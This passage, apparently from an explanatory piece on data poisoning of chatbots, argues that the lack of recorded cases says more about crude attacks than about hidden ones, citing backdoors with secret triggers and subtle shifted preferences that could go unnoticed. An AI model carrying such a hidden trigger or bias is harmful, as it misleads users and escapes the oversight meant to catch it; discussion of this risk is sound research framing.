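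The lack of recorded cases is stronger evidence against crude attacks than against hidden ones. If poisoning had made a popular chatbot produce gibberish, or repeat an obvious lie without searching the web, millions of users could have noticed and researchers could have reproduced the behavior. A backdoor with a secret trigger, or a preference that shifts two answers in a hundred, could go unnoticed for as long as the model stayed in use.
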